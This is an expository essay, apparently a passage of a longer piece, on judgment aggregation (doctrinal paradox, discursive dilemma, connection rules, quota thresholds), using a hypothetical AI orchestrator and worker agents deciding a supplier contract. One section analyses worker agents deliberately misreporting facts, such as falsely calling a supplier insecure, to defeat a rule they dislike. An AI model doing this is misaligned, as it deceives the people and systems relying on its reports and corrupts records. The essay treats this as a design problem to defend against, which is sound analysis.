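# Who supplies the rule that connects subanswers to a final conclusion

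## Premises, conclusions and the rule between them

A group that has to settle a complicated question often splits it into parts, answers the parts, and works out the final answer from them. A hiring committee judges a candidate's teaching and research before deciding whether to appoint her, and an appeal court goes through the issues in a case before finding for one side. Some AI systems now work this way too, with one program handing out parts of a task to others and assembling the results. In each case the last step needs a rule that connects the partial answers to the final one, and somebody has to supply it. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study such problems formally in the theory of judgment aggregation. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, describes the field's main question as how a group can make consistent judgments on a set of propositions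 based on its members' individual judgments.

### The contract case

The field's standard example is a lawsuit. A plaintiff claims damages for breach of contract, and three judges hear the case. The law (in a simplified form) makes the defendant owe damages if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, sets out the judges' opinions like this:

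| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Damages owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly to the case as he or she sees it. If the court counts votes on damages, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts votes on validity and on breach separately, a majority finds a valid contract, a majority finds a breach, and the law then requires the court to award damages.

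Judges 1 and 3 form the majority that thinks the contract valid, judges 2 and 3 form the majority that sees a breach, and only judge 3 belongs to both. This pattern is fairly unusual, since three judges can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 different combinations and only 6 of those produce the conflict (the six ways of assigning the table's three rows to three judges). Kornhauser and Sager (2004) remark in *The Many as One* that in most cases the way the court counts votes does not change the result.

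A majority can accept each premise even when everyone rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee denies a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, but none of them favours giving up the pay rise.

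With an "and" rule, anyone who accepts the outcome accepts every condition for it, so voting on the outcome can only be stricter than voting on the conditions. An "or" rule reverses this, so voting on the outcome can only be more lenient. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001) gives an example in which three employees will bring in a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure them that everyone is doing their share. One employee accepts only the productivity ground, another only the reassurance ground, and the third accepts neither. Each ground loses two to one, even though two of the three employees favor the clock.

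### The terms

The premises are the subquestions whose answers bear on the outcome. In the lawsuit, they are whether the contract was valid (a) and whether the defendant breached it (b). The conclusion (c) is the question the group has to settle in the end, here whether the defendant owes damages. The connection rule, which lawyers call the doctrine, determines which answers to the premises make the conclusion true. In this case, the rule is "c if and only if a and b".

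The agenda is the set of propositions that the members judge. By convention it includes each proposition's negation, so a court that votes on validity (a), breach (b) and damages (c) has an agenda of six propositions. The connection rule is not on the agenda. List treats it as a stipulation built into the logic, so a set of answers counts as consistent only if it is consistent together with "c if and only if a and b". By that test each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers (a, b and not-c) are not.

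Under the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them by the connection rule. Majorities accept a and b, so the group concludes c. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member reaches a conclusion alone and the group votes only on that, which yields not-c. Legal scholars call these issue-by-issue and case-by-case voting. The conclusion-based procedure gives the group a verdict but no view of its own on the premises. In the example, the court has found for the defendant without having found, as a court, that the contract was invalid or that there was no breach.

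Whether a proposition is a premise or a conclusion depends on how the group has organised its question. List and Pettit point out that nothing intrinsic to a proposition determines whether it should come first. One person may settle "a and b" directly and let that answer shape their view on a, while another starts from a and b separately. List and Pettit require premises to be logically independent, so that any combination of answers is possible. Otherwise the same conflict could arise among the premises.

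### The rule and the vote

The connection rule determines which conclusion follows from the subanswers, while the voting method determines which propositions the group votes on and how many votes a proposition needs to pass. People confuse the two because both seem to decide the case, but either can change without the other.

If the same three judges apply the same law but each premise requires unanimous support, neither premise passes, and the plaintiff loses even under the premise-based procedure. The conflict also disappears if the judges keep majority voting but the law awards damages for either a valid contract or a breach, though no legal system would adopt such a law. All three judges accept at least one of the two premises, so the plaintiff wins under both procedures.

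Mongin says the doctrine both identifies the issues a case raises and determines which answer on the case follows from each possible set of answers to them. Neither task involves counting votes. A judge sitting alone needs the doctrine as much as a panel does, but needs no voting method. On a panel, the doctrine applies whichever voting method the court uses. Kornhauser and Sager note that even when a court counts only votes on the outcome, each judge still has to ask whether there was a valid contract and whether there was a material breach, because the doctrine makes liability depend on both.

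The law therefore does not settle which procedure to use. Voting on the outcome respects the decision that each judge would have made alone, while voting on the issues gives the court's decision the same kind of reasons that support an individual judge's decision. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed that judges face the conflict openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale is more important and how serious the consequences are. The metavote would decide only how to count the judges' votes, not whether liability requires both a valid contract and a breach.

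### Where the problem came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions two early writers who glimpsed the problem, Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. The modern discussion began with Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, American legal scholars who wanted to know how the law changes when panels rather than single judges decide cases. In the United States, appeals go to panels, often of three judges, and the Supreme Court has nine.

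Accounts differ on when Kornhauser and Sager found the conflict they later called the doctrinal paradox. List credits their 1986 article, *Unpacking the Court*, with the contract example. Mongin insists that the paradox is not in that article, that Kornhauser first defined it in 1992, and that the contract case became central only in the joint article of 1993. Mongin's dating looks more likely. In the 1986 abstract, Kornhauser and Sager take the rather optimistic view that a court will act consistently from case to case if each of its judges does. They considered coherence harder to achieve because it also depends on how far the judges agree about what coherence requires. That worry concerns a body of law built up over many cases, whereas the doctrinal paradox can arise within a single case.

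Pettit took the problem out of the courtroom and renamed it the discursive dilemma. He preferred "discursive" because the problem needs no shared legal doctrine, only a group that makes its judgments on the basis of reasons. He preferred "dilemma" because strictly speaking nothing paradoxical happens; the group simply has two options and each has a cost. If it follows the premises, it may adopt a conclusion that most members reject. If it follows the votes on the conclusion, it may contradict premises that most members accept. Pettit pictures the premise-based option as a meeting in which the chairperson takes a show of hands on each premise and then lets logic settle the outcome. (Mongin thinks that the renaming also changed the problem itself, a contrast that matters once the rule's own status is in dispute.)

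With Christian List, Pettit then showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that turn members' judgments into group judgments on an agenda containing at least two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. They require a procedure to accept every combination of individually rational opinions, give every member equal weight, and satisfy systematicity, which means that the group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers to that proposition, in the same way for all propositions. They prove that no procedure meets all three conditions and always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

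The premise-based procedure escapes the theorem by giving up systematicity. The group votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them. This is a respectable solution, and probably the most natural one for an organisation that has to give reasons for its decisions. But it works only for a group that already has a list of premises and a rule for getting from them to the conclusion. List and Pettit concede that members will not always agree on which propositions to put first. Members may also disagree about the rule.

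### The supplier example

Suppose a company leaves a purchase to a pipeline of AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to worker agents and assembles the final answer. The orchestrator asks three workers whether a supplier's security is adequate (a) and whether its price is within budget (b), and it signs the contract (c) if and only if a and b. Two of the workers would also require timely delivery (s) if the decision were theirs. For simplicity, assume all three have the same file on the supplier and agree that its security is adequate, its price is within budget and its delivery will be late.

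| | a: security | b: price | s: delivery | Rule the worker would use | c by that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | yes | no | c if and only if a and b | sign |
| Worker 2 | yes | yes | no | c if and only if a and b and s | do not sign |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | c if and only if a and b and s | do not sign |

The orchestrator signs, with unanimous support on everything that it asked. A vote on c would have gone two to one against.

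This resembles the contract case, with yes on every premise and no on the conclusion, but the judges share a rule and disagree about the contract and the breach, while the workers agree about everything in the file and disagree about the rule. Changing the voting threshold on a and b would not help, because those votes are already unanimous. Nobody could detect the dispute from the answers either, since s is not on the agenda and no worker has had a reason to mention it. If the orchestrator had given security to one worker and price to another, as a pipeline may well do to save effort, there might have been no worker able to form a view on c.

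So the question is where "c if and only if a and b" comes from, and there are three answers to it.

The rule may be external, meaning that someone with authority fixed it beforehand and the members are not asked to judge it. It constrains the result, and the members judge only the premises or apply the rule as given. List and Pettit's examples of groups that work more or less like this include promotions committees, trusts bound by instructions and public bodies with a specific brief. In the supplier example, the external rule comes from the orchestrator or whoever configured it. A court's doctrine is also external, though less purely than the toy case suggests. Mongin observes that the more a doctrine rests on earlier judgments and the less on statute, the closer judges come to making the law they apply.

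The rule may be internal, meaning that it is on the agenda with a, b and c, and members may reject it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) includes the doctrine as an extra column in the contract table, and all three judges answer yes to it. Workers 2 and 3 would answer no in such a column.

The rule may also be private, with each member reasoning by their own rule and the group never adopting one. Kornhauser and Sager give the example of three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both want the better food, but Patricia thinks the bistro has it and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but she cares about distance, and the bistro is closer. The bistro wins by two to one, and it would be odd to tell Jane that her vote does not count because her friends go by quality. Kornhauser and Sager think this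 obvious because a restaurant is a matter of preference, on which each person has the final say. A judgment, in their usage, is held to standards outside the person who makes it. Whether a company should sign with a supplier who will deliver late looks much more like a judgment, so the workers may not be able to leave the rule to each member as the friends did.

Private rules and conclusion-based votes often go together, but people can vote on a conclusion alone while sharing one rule, as when the judges in the contract case vote only on damages but all reason by the same external doctrine. A two-to-one vote against signing might therefore come from workers who accept the orchestrator's rule but doubt the supplier's security, or from workers 2 and 3, who don't doubt the security but object to the rule. An orchestrator that collects only the votes on c cannot tell which.

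## Keeping the rule outside the vote

The simplest way to handle a dispute over the connection rule is not to let the members vote on it. A court applies the law of contract even if its judges would have written it differently, and the orchestrator in the supplier example signs if and only if a and b both hold, whatever workers 2 and 3 think about late delivery. There are good reasons for this approach, though it may look high-handed.

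### Why fix the rule in advance

The workers have read one file about one supplier. It tells them how the supplier protects its data and what it charges, but not why the company accepts late delivery. The company may keep six months of stock in a warehouse. Worker 2's view that delivery matters could be right for purchasing in general but wrong for this company, and a vote on the rule would give that view the same weight as the judgment of someone who knows about the warehouse. Asking only about security and price limits the workers to questions they can answer.

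Some rules don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Judgment aggregation under constraints* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives the example of a budget that cannot cover more spending on education, healthcare and defence all at once. A cabinet can vote on each increase, and even on whether the limit is sensible, but its votes don't change how much money is available.

A fixed rule also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. In the contract case, majorities of the judges found a valid contract and a breach, but two of the three rejected damages. Suppose that in the next lawsuit judges 1 and 3 accept both premises and judge 2 accepts neither. The majorities on the premises are again two to one, but now two judges favour damages. A court that votes on the outcome denies damages to the first plaintiff and awards them to the second, although the majority findings were the same in both cases. A court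 that applies a fixed rule to those findings would decide both cases the same way. Private rules make the inconsistency worse. If the company draws three workers from a larger pool for every purchase, and the pool is divided over delivery, two suppliers with identical files can get different answers depending on which workers are drawn.

Then there is the temptation to choose the rule that gives the answer one wants. Once everybody knows that security and price are fine and delivery will be late, choosing "c if and only if a and b" is the same thing as choosing to sign. A worker who wants the contract will argue that security and price are what matter, a worker who doesn't will discover the importance of punctuality, and both will sound principled. Fixing the rule before anyone opens the file prevents this. "Anyone" has to include the orchestrator, though. An orchestrator that reads the subanswers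 and only then decides how to combine them has kept the rule out of the workers' hands while leaving itself free to pick the outcome. (Its choice of which questions to ask gives it power too, even under a rule fixed in advance.)

### Doctrine as a rule of inference

Mongin has a different argument, about what a legal doctrine is. He writes v for the contract's validity, b for the breach and d for damages, so that the doctrine is "d if and only if v and b". List and Pettit put that doctrine to the vote, and the discursive dilemma is then a contradiction among four majority verdicts: yes to v, yes to b, no to d and yes to the doctrine. The doctrinal paradox is a clash between voting on the case and voting on the issues, so stating it requires separating the issues from the case. The discursive dilemma can be stated without that separation.

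Mongin grants that List and Pettit's change made a successful theory possible, but he thinks it lost something. The change assumes that ordinary propositional logic can express a doctrine and that a court votes on the doctrine in the same way as everything else. More basically, it assumes that a doctrine can be judged true or false, when it may be closer to a command or a rule.

There is something to this. Suppose the court does vote on the doctrine and accepts it. It now has v, b and "d if and only if v and b", and to reach d it still has to apply a rule of logic that it hasn't voted on. Putting that rule on the agenda as well would only move the problem along. Every group that reasons at all uses some rule without voting on it, so it is no objection to an external doctrine that the judges use it in this way. (It is no proof that doctrine belongs there either. Hardly anyone disputes the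 laws of logic, and people dispute legal doctrine all the time.)

Mongin, like List, builds the doctrine into the logic, so the court can rely on it in every inference without voting on it. The court then treats the doctrine "rather like a rule of decision". Mongin does not claim that this model is always right. He reads legal theory as suggesting only that judges do not normally vote on the doctrine, though sometimes they may. He also describes an intermediate model, closer to Kornhauser and Sager's own remarks, in which judges come to agree on the doctrine informally. The doctrine stays on the agenda without a formal vote, and the only requirement is that the court accept it if every judge does.

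Dietrich and List (2009), in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*, use the same formal device but write the rules down in a separate constraint set. They call a set of judgments inconsistent relative to the constraints when it clashes with them. They point out that the mathematics is the same whether a rule is built into the logic or kept separate, and that theorems carry over from one version to the other. The two versions describe a dissenter differently, however. Dietrich and List object that building a constraint into the logic confuses contradicting oneself with breaking a requirement that comes from outside.

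Worker 2, for example, accepts a and b and rejects c. If the orchestrator's rule is part of the logic, worker 2 has contradicted itself, but if the rule is a listed constraint, worker 2 has only departed from company policy. The second description is accurate, and an orchestrator that relied on the first would mistake a disagreement for a malfunction.

### What the group gains

With the doctrine off the agenda and v and b as the premises, the premise-based procedure with majority voting always gives a consistent result. The reasoning is short. An odd number of judges always gives a definite majority answer on v and on b. That leaves four possible pairs of answers:

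| v | b | d, by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

Each pair is possible and the rule assigns each exactly one verdict, so no combination of opinions among the judges can produce a contradiction.

This guarantee is arguably trivial. The procedure never uses the votes on d, so they cannot interfere with it. A less obvious guarantee is that a court with two premises never awards damages that all of its judges oppose. If a majority accepts v and a majority accepts b, the two majorities share at least one judge, because each contains more than half the members. That judge accepts both premises and therefore, under the shared doctrine, accepts d.

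The guarantee fails with three premises, because three majorities need not have a member in common. In the pay-rise example they had none. Mongin's general test uses sets of statements that are contradictory under the rule but stop being contradictory if any one statement is removed. If such a set contains three or more premises, majority voting on the premises can contradict a unanimous conclusion. In the contract case the largest such set is "v, b and not-d", which contains only two premises.

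Keeping the rule outside the vote also widens what is possible in principle. Suppose a group wants a procedure that decides each proposition using only the votes on it (a condition called independence), accepts whatever every member accepts, always returns a complete and consistent set of answers, and does not simply copy one member. A theorem due in this form to Dokow and Holzman, which Mongin presents as the central result of the field, identifies the agendas for which no such procedure exists. The contract agenda is one of them if it includes the doctrine as a statement of ordinary logic, but not if the doctrine is left out.

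On the reduced agenda, a rejection can force other rejections but never an acceptance. Rejecting v forces the court to reject d, and if the court has accepted v, rejecting d forces it to reject b. A court can therefore accept only what all its judges accept and reject the rest without contradicting itself. In the contract case, it would find no valid contract, no breach and no damages, which is consistent.

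### Rules for ballots and rules for results

All of this assumes that the members obey the same rule as the group. Dietrich and List's constraint set, for example, applies to both individual and collective judgments. Ulle Endriss, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, drops this assumption in *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (2018), using a rationality constraint to define acceptable ballots and a separate feasibility constraint to define acceptable results.

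His example is a town council with three projects and money for only two. The councillors are supposed to judge each project on its merits and leave the budget to the voting procedure. Since each of them wants to please somebody, the only irrational choice would be to support no project.

| | School | Summer of Culture | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 2 | no | no | yes |
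| Councillor 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Councillor 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Councillor 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every ballot is acceptable, but the majority has approved three projects and the town can pay for two. Endriss suggests choosing the affordable result that agrees with the councillors' answers most often. School plus culture ties with school plus car park at nine agreements out of fifteen, and he would lean towards the car park because the other choice overrules councillor 2 on everything.

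He then proves that majority voting is safe exactly when two conditions hold. Every acceptable ballot must satisfy the constraint on results, and wherever that constraint links three or more propositions, the ballots must also obey a tighter requirement that links at most two. The budget limit links three projects. It would have been safe if no councillor had backed both the school and the culture programme. Any two majorities share at least one councillor, so majorities for both projects would have required someone to back both.

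In the contract case every ballot obeys the rule that binds the court, and the trouble comes from the doctrine itself, which links three propositions. In the supplier case, by contrast, workers 2 and 3 break the rule that binds the result by voting yes on both premises and no on signing. Endriss proves in one step that allowing such ballots can produce an unacceptable result. If every member submits the same acceptable ballot that breaks the constraint on results, the majority result is that ballot, so it breaks the constraint too. Colley (2019), in a master's thesis that Endriss supervised, looked for properties that guarantee acceptable results when the two constraints differ.

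One could instead let members break the rule and require only the result to follow it. Computer scientists do this in belief merging, the study of how to combine conflicting databases or sensor readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a submission that violates the rule still counts, but it cannot become the result. A common method picks the permitted result that differs from the submissions in the fewest places.

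This method works less well when every worker's answers break the rule. Suppose all three workers answer yes to security, yes to price and no to signing. The orchestrator's rule permits four results, and three of them tie at one changed answer per worker: "secure, affordable, sign", "insecure, affordable, don't sign" and "secure, over budget, don't sign". The method therefore ranks signing a contract that no worker wants equal to recording a security failure that no worker found. The premise-based procedure at least keeps the unanimous findings on security and price.

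### Jurors who find facts and a judge who applies the law

American federal courts have a similar procedure for civil trials. Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge ask the jury for a special verdict, a set of written findings on the issues of fact. The jury does not say who wins. The judge applies the law to the findings and enters judgment. Under the more familiar general verdict, the judge explains the law, and the jurors find the facts, apply the law themselves and announce only the winner and any damages.

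The difference matters most when jurors dislike the law. In a few American states, a plaintiff who was even slightly careless generally recovers nothing for an injury caused by someone else's negligence. Jurors who find this harsh can return a general verdict for the plaintiff, and nobody will know whether they thought the plaintiff was careful or ignored the rule. With a special verdict, they state whether the defendant was careless, whether that caused the injury, and whether the plaintiff was also careless. If they answer yes to all three, the judge applies the rule and enters judgment for the defendant, whatever the jurors think of the law.

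The argument for an external rule applies well to juries. Jurors have heard the witnesses and can judge as well as anyone who ran the red light. But they have no particular expertise in tort law, and a plaintiff's chances should not depend on whether they approve of it.

Federal civil juries must also be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. If all the jurors endorse every finding and accept the law, they all accept the judgment that follows, so the conflict in the contract case cannot arise. When the findings are unanimous, any remaining dispute must be about the rule.

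Rule 49 also deals with questions that the judge forgot to ask. If an issue never goes to the jury and a party does not demand it before the jurors retire, that party loses the right to a jury finding on it. The judge may then decide the issue, and if the judge says nothing, the law treats the silence as a finding that fits the judgment. This is harsh, but the parties have lawyers whose job includes noticing missing questions. In the supplier example, the missing question is about delivery, and its absence favours signing. Nobody will object unless the designer has given some agent the job of noticing missing questions.

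### When every worker would have refused

If worker 1 in the supplier example also requires timely delivery, all three workers would refuse to sign because the supplier will deliver late. The orchestrator still signs, because all three say that security is adequate and the price is within budget.

This cannot happen under a shared rule. If every member accepts a, every member accepts b, and every member reasons by "c if and only if a and b", then every member accepts c. A group with a shared rule can still adopt a conclusion that all its members reject, but only when members disagree about the premises, and the group can guard against this by requiring wider agreement on each premise before it acts. That safeguard would not help the three workers, because they already agree completely on the premises.

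Unanimity preservation, the standard formal safeguard, does not catch this either. It requires a group to accept whatever all its members accept, but it covers only propositions on the agenda. An orchestrator that asks its workers only about a and b satisfies it, and the violation appears only if somebody also asks them about c.

A defender of external rules can fairly reply that the workers agree on a question that was not theirs to decide. If the company has considered delivery and decided that it doesn't matter, three workers who think otherwise lack the relevant information, and their agreement adds little if they all got the idea from the same place. Similarly, a judge can enter judgment against a sympathetic plaintiff without the jury's approval, and a jury's unanimous dislike of the law is no reason for the judge to think the law is different.

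This reply holds only if whoever wrote the rule considered delivery. Rules also leave things out because nobody thought of them, and the workers' answers on a and b look the same either way. If the omission was an oversight, the workers' unanimous refusal is the best available sign that the rule is incomplete, and a pipeline that collects no answers on c misses it.

The orchestrator can keep the rule external and still ask the workers about c as a nonbinding check. Rule 49 has a version of this, in which the jury returns a general verdict and also answers written questions of fact. If the answers are consistent with one another but conflict with the verdict, the judge may enter judgment on the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial, but may not enter judgment on the verdict. The jurors' own conclusion therefore never overrides the law, but it can prompt further review.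 An orchestrator could likewise refer the purchase to a person when the workers unanimously answer "don't sign" and the rule's result is to sign. The drawback is that each worker needs enough of the file to judge the whole purchase, which may be too much effort for a pipeline that splits the work to reduce it.

### Misreporting a premise to defeat the rule

So far the workers have answered honestly, but worker 2 may have a reason not to if it knows the orchestrator's rule, thinks it wrong and cares about the outcome. Its honest answers, yes to security and yes to price, help bring about a contract it opposes, while falsely reporting that security is inadequate might stop the purchase. If the orchestrator had asked only for a vote on c, worker 2 could have honestly voted no.

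Dietrich and List have analysed this kind of manipulation formally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on their work and on Dietrich's own, reports that independence protects a procedure against it, because members then have no interest in submitting insincere judgments to get a better outcome. The premise-based procedure violates independence because the group's answer on c depends on the votes on a and b. A member who cares about c therefore has a motive to vote insincerely on a and b.

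A judge can have a reason to misreport a premise under a shared rule too. Judge 1 in the contract case thinks the contract is valid, sees no breach and opposes damages. If judge 1 falsely denies that the contract was valid, validity fails two to one and the defendant wins. But under the shared doctrine, a judge who accepts both premises also accepts damages, and so has nothing to gain by lying. When the rule itself is in dispute, even a worker who agrees with everyone about all the facts has a reason to misreport one.

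The damage a lie does depends on how the pipeline assigns the work. If three workers judge each premise, worker 2 alone changes nothing, because the other two still pass both premises. Workers 2 and 3 together can stop the purchase, but not if one denies only security and the other denies only price, since each premise then passes by two to one. They are sure to stop it if each denies both. The orchestrator then declines to sign, as it would have after an honest vote on c, but the company now has a false record that the supplier is neither secure nor affordable. If the pipeline assigns only one worker to each premise, one false answer is enough to stop the purchase.

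The obvious defence is to withhold the rule from the workers, because a worker that doesn't know what its answers lead to cannot aim them at a result. Partly for this reason, American courts have long disagreed about whether a judge should tell jurors the effect of their answers in a special verdict. But workers can sometimes guess the effect, as when they are asked whether a supplier's price is within budget. Secrecy also prevents them from pointing out flaws in the rule, such as that it omits delivery.

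Checking the answers is a better defence where possible. Whether a price is within budget is simple arithmetic, so a second check exposes a false report. Security depends more on judgment, so dissenting workers would probably put their false answers there. An external rule is easiest to defend when its premises are narrow and easy to verify, which is also when there is least reason to doubt that members can answer them correctly.

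Switching to a merging method that picks the result with the fewest changed answers generally doesn't prevent manipulation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a method becomes safe if it treats any two different ballots as equally far apart, but then it ignores how close each ballot is to the result, which was the point of measuring distance.

An orchestrator can also give the workers a place to state the objection, such as a field for reasons not to sign that has no effect on a, b or c. Worker 2 can then object without lying. If it cares enough about the outcome, it still gets more of what it wants by lying, so such a field mostly helps with workers that would rather be accurate but had no way to state their objections.

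The false answer may also affect decisions made after the purchase. Mongin suggests treating the doctrinal paradox as a problem of successive decisions, in which a fourth judge arrives after the other three and must decide which of their findings to build on. In a company, the fourth judge might be another pipeline that finds "security inadequate" in the supplier's record and rejects the supplier under a rule that nobody disputes.

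## Putting the rule to the members as a proposition

Workers 2 and 3 would have less reason to lie about the supplier's security if the orchestrator also asked them about its rule. Besides asking about security (a), price (b) and signing (c), it could ask whether the company should sign if and only if a and b both hold. The rule would then be internal. Worker 2 could honestly answer yes, yes, no and no, and anyone who read the answers could see that the dispute is about the rule.

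Mongin recounts that List and Pettit treated legal doctrine as a proposition to be voted on, writing it as the formula c ↔ (a ∧ b), where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". A court that votes on this formula along with the other propositions can reject its own doctrine.

It can even do so by accident. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, suppose that the court takes majority votes on a, b and c and works out the status of the doctrine from the results. The court has accepted a, accepted b and rejected c, so it has to deny that c holds if and only if a and b do. Every judge accepts the doctrine, and the court denies it. (They admit that this is an unconventional choice of premises, but a pipeline that inferred company policy from a log of past votes would be making it.)

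A group that puts its rule on the agenda has to vote on the rule itself. It also has to decide how many votes the rule needs and what a member who votes against it has committed to.

### A central bank's forecast

Some groups need to decide on the connection rule as well as the facts. A panel might agree that the ozone hole has passed a certain size and still disagree about whether that justifies a tax on kerosene. *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications* (Dietrich 2010) uses this case among others, but its main example is a three-member central bank board that disagrees about whether growth will pick up (a), whether inflation will pick up (b), and whether inflation will pick up if growth does (a → b). The connection rule is a → b, which runs in one direction only, since inflation might also rise for other reasons.

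| | a: growth | a → b: if growth, then inflation | b: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent. Member 2 thinks that growth would bring inflation but expects no growth, and member 3 expects growth but doesn't think inflation has to follow. Both therefore reject b, but each is outvoted two to one, member 2 on the premise and member 3 on the rule. So the board accepts that growth will pick up and that inflation will pick up if growth does, but denies that inflation will pick up.

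This case has the same structure as the contract case, except that the rule replaces one of the premises. The board could again use the premise-based procedure, voting on a and on a → b and deriving b, but this would commit it to a forecast that two of its three members reject. Dietrich notes that either of those two could reverse the forecast by pretending to reject both a and a → b.

He says the common view is that a group in this position has to stop deciding each proposition by the votes on that proposition alone. He thinks this view often rests on a mistake about the word "if".

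### What a vote against the rule means

In classical logic, "if a then b" is false only when a is true and b is false. Logicians call this the material conditional. Denying it therefore means asserting a and denying b. On that reading, a board member who says that growth need not bring inflation has predicted growth without inflation, even if she expects no growth at all.

The orchestrator's two-way rule fares worse. The formula c ↔ (a ∧ b) is true when its two sides have the same truth value, so anyone who denies it holds that exactly one side is true. That settles c in every case:

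| a | b | c, if the group accepts the rule | c, if the group denies the rule (classical logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | yes |

A group that denies the rule must reject c if it accepts both a and b, and must accept c if it rejects a. Denying "sign if and only if the supplier is secure and affordable" is therefore equivalent to asserting "sign if and only if the supplier is insecure or over budget", which presumably no critic of the rule means.

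The problem doesn't show in the supplier example, because workers 2 and 3 accept a and b, reject c and deny the rule, which happens to be the one combination that classical logic allows them. Suppose the next supplier is insecure. Worker 2 refuses to sign, because it requires security as well as punctual delivery, but it still rejects the orchestrator's rule. In classical logic, it has contradicted itself. The same happens if the next supplier is secure, affordable and punctual, because worker 2 would sign and still reject a rule that ignores delivery. An orchestrator that checked the answers for classical consistency would discard worker 2's answers in both cases. Mongin makes the same point about judges who think that liability depends on an issue that the agenda leaves out.

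### Reading "if" as "if it were"

Dietrich points out that the sentence "if the sun stops shining then we burn" is true on the material reading because the sun does not stop shining, though most people would call it false. In ordinary speech, "if a then b" is a claim about what would happen if a were true, whether or not it is. Philosophers call this a subjunctive conditional. Dietrich and Mongin suggest restating the contract doctrine in this way: the defendant would owe compensation if and only if the contract were valid and he had broken it.

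Around 1970, the American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out the logic of such conditionals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The phrase "if a were true" refers to worlds that are similar to the actual one and in which a holds. These include the actual world if a is in fact true. The conditional a → b is true when b holds in all of these worlds.

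Someone who accepts a and a → b has to accept b, because the actual world is then among the worlds where the conditional requires b. But someone who denies a → b claims only that b fails in at least one of those worlds, which need not be the actual one. A board member can expect both growth and inflation and still deny that growth brings inflation, because she thinks growth could easily come without it.

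A two-way rule combines "if a and b then c" with "if c then a and b", and denying it means claiming that at least one of these fails. So a group that denies the rule can accept or reject c, whether it accepts both a and b or rejects a. Worker 2 can object to the orchestrator's rule regardless of what the file contains.

The choice among conditional logics matters more than Mongin allows when he says any of the standard systems will do. In the system Lewis preferred, "if a then b" is true whenever a and b both are. A worker who accepted a, b and c would then have to accept "if a and b then c", and the orchestrator would have to discard worker 2's ballot on the punctual supplier after all. Dietrich uses a weaker system without this principle. That system seems to fit connection rules better, because worker 2's objection is about suppliers in general, and one supplier that happens to deliver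 on time does not answer it.

### How many votes a rule needs

Dietrich next lets the group vote separately on every proposition, including the rule, but with different thresholds. Under a quota rule, the group accepts a proposition p if at least m_p of the n members accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation.

For agendas made up of simple propositions and one-way rules between them, Dietrich proves that a quota rule never produces a contradiction if and only if every rule a → b on the agenda satisfies

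m_b ≤ m_a + m_(a→b) − n.

The proof is by counting. On the subjunctive reading, the group can contradict itself only by accepting a and a → b and rejecting b. A longer chain of rules can lead to a contradiction only if one of its steps does. Suppose a and a → b both pass, so at least m_a members accept a and at least m_(a→b) accept the rule. Since there are only n members, at least m_a + m_(a→b) − n of them accept both, and all of these accept b. If b needs no more votes than that, it passes too. If b needs more, the group can contradict itself, because it is possible that exactly that many members accept both and nobody else accepts b.

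Simple majority voting on the central bank's board fails the test, because 2 is more than 2 + 2 − 3. If the rule needs all three votes and the other two propositions need two, the test becomes 2 ≤ 2 + 3 − 3, which holds. The board then accepts that growth will pick up, rejects the rule because member 3 objects, and rejects the claim that inflation will pick up. Dietrich suggests requiring three quarters of the votes for a and for the rule, and a majority for b. On a board of three, a and the rule would then each need every vote, and the board would reject all three propositions. On the material reading this would be a contradiction, because rejecting the rule would mean accepting that growth will pick up.

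A proposition that needs m_p of the n votes can pass with up to n − m_p dissenters. Under the inequality, b must be able to pass with at least as many dissenters as a and the rule allow combined, so a reason never needs fewer votes than the claim it supports. In a long chain, the number of permitted dissenters grows. In Dietrich's example with ten members and three levels of propositions, every rule and every starting proposition needs 8 votes, so the threshold can be at most 6 at the second level and 4 at the third. A pipeline in which agents build on each other's subanswers would have the same problem, and its last conclusion might have to pass with minority support.

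On the classical reading, anyone who accepts b or rejects a has to accept "if a then b", so the rule must pass whenever b passes or a fails. The only thresholds that work are unanimity for a and a single vote each for b and for the rule. If the agenda has a chain of two rules, no thresholds work, because the middle proposition would need unanimity as a premise and a single vote as a conclusion.

### Nine workers and a rule with two premises

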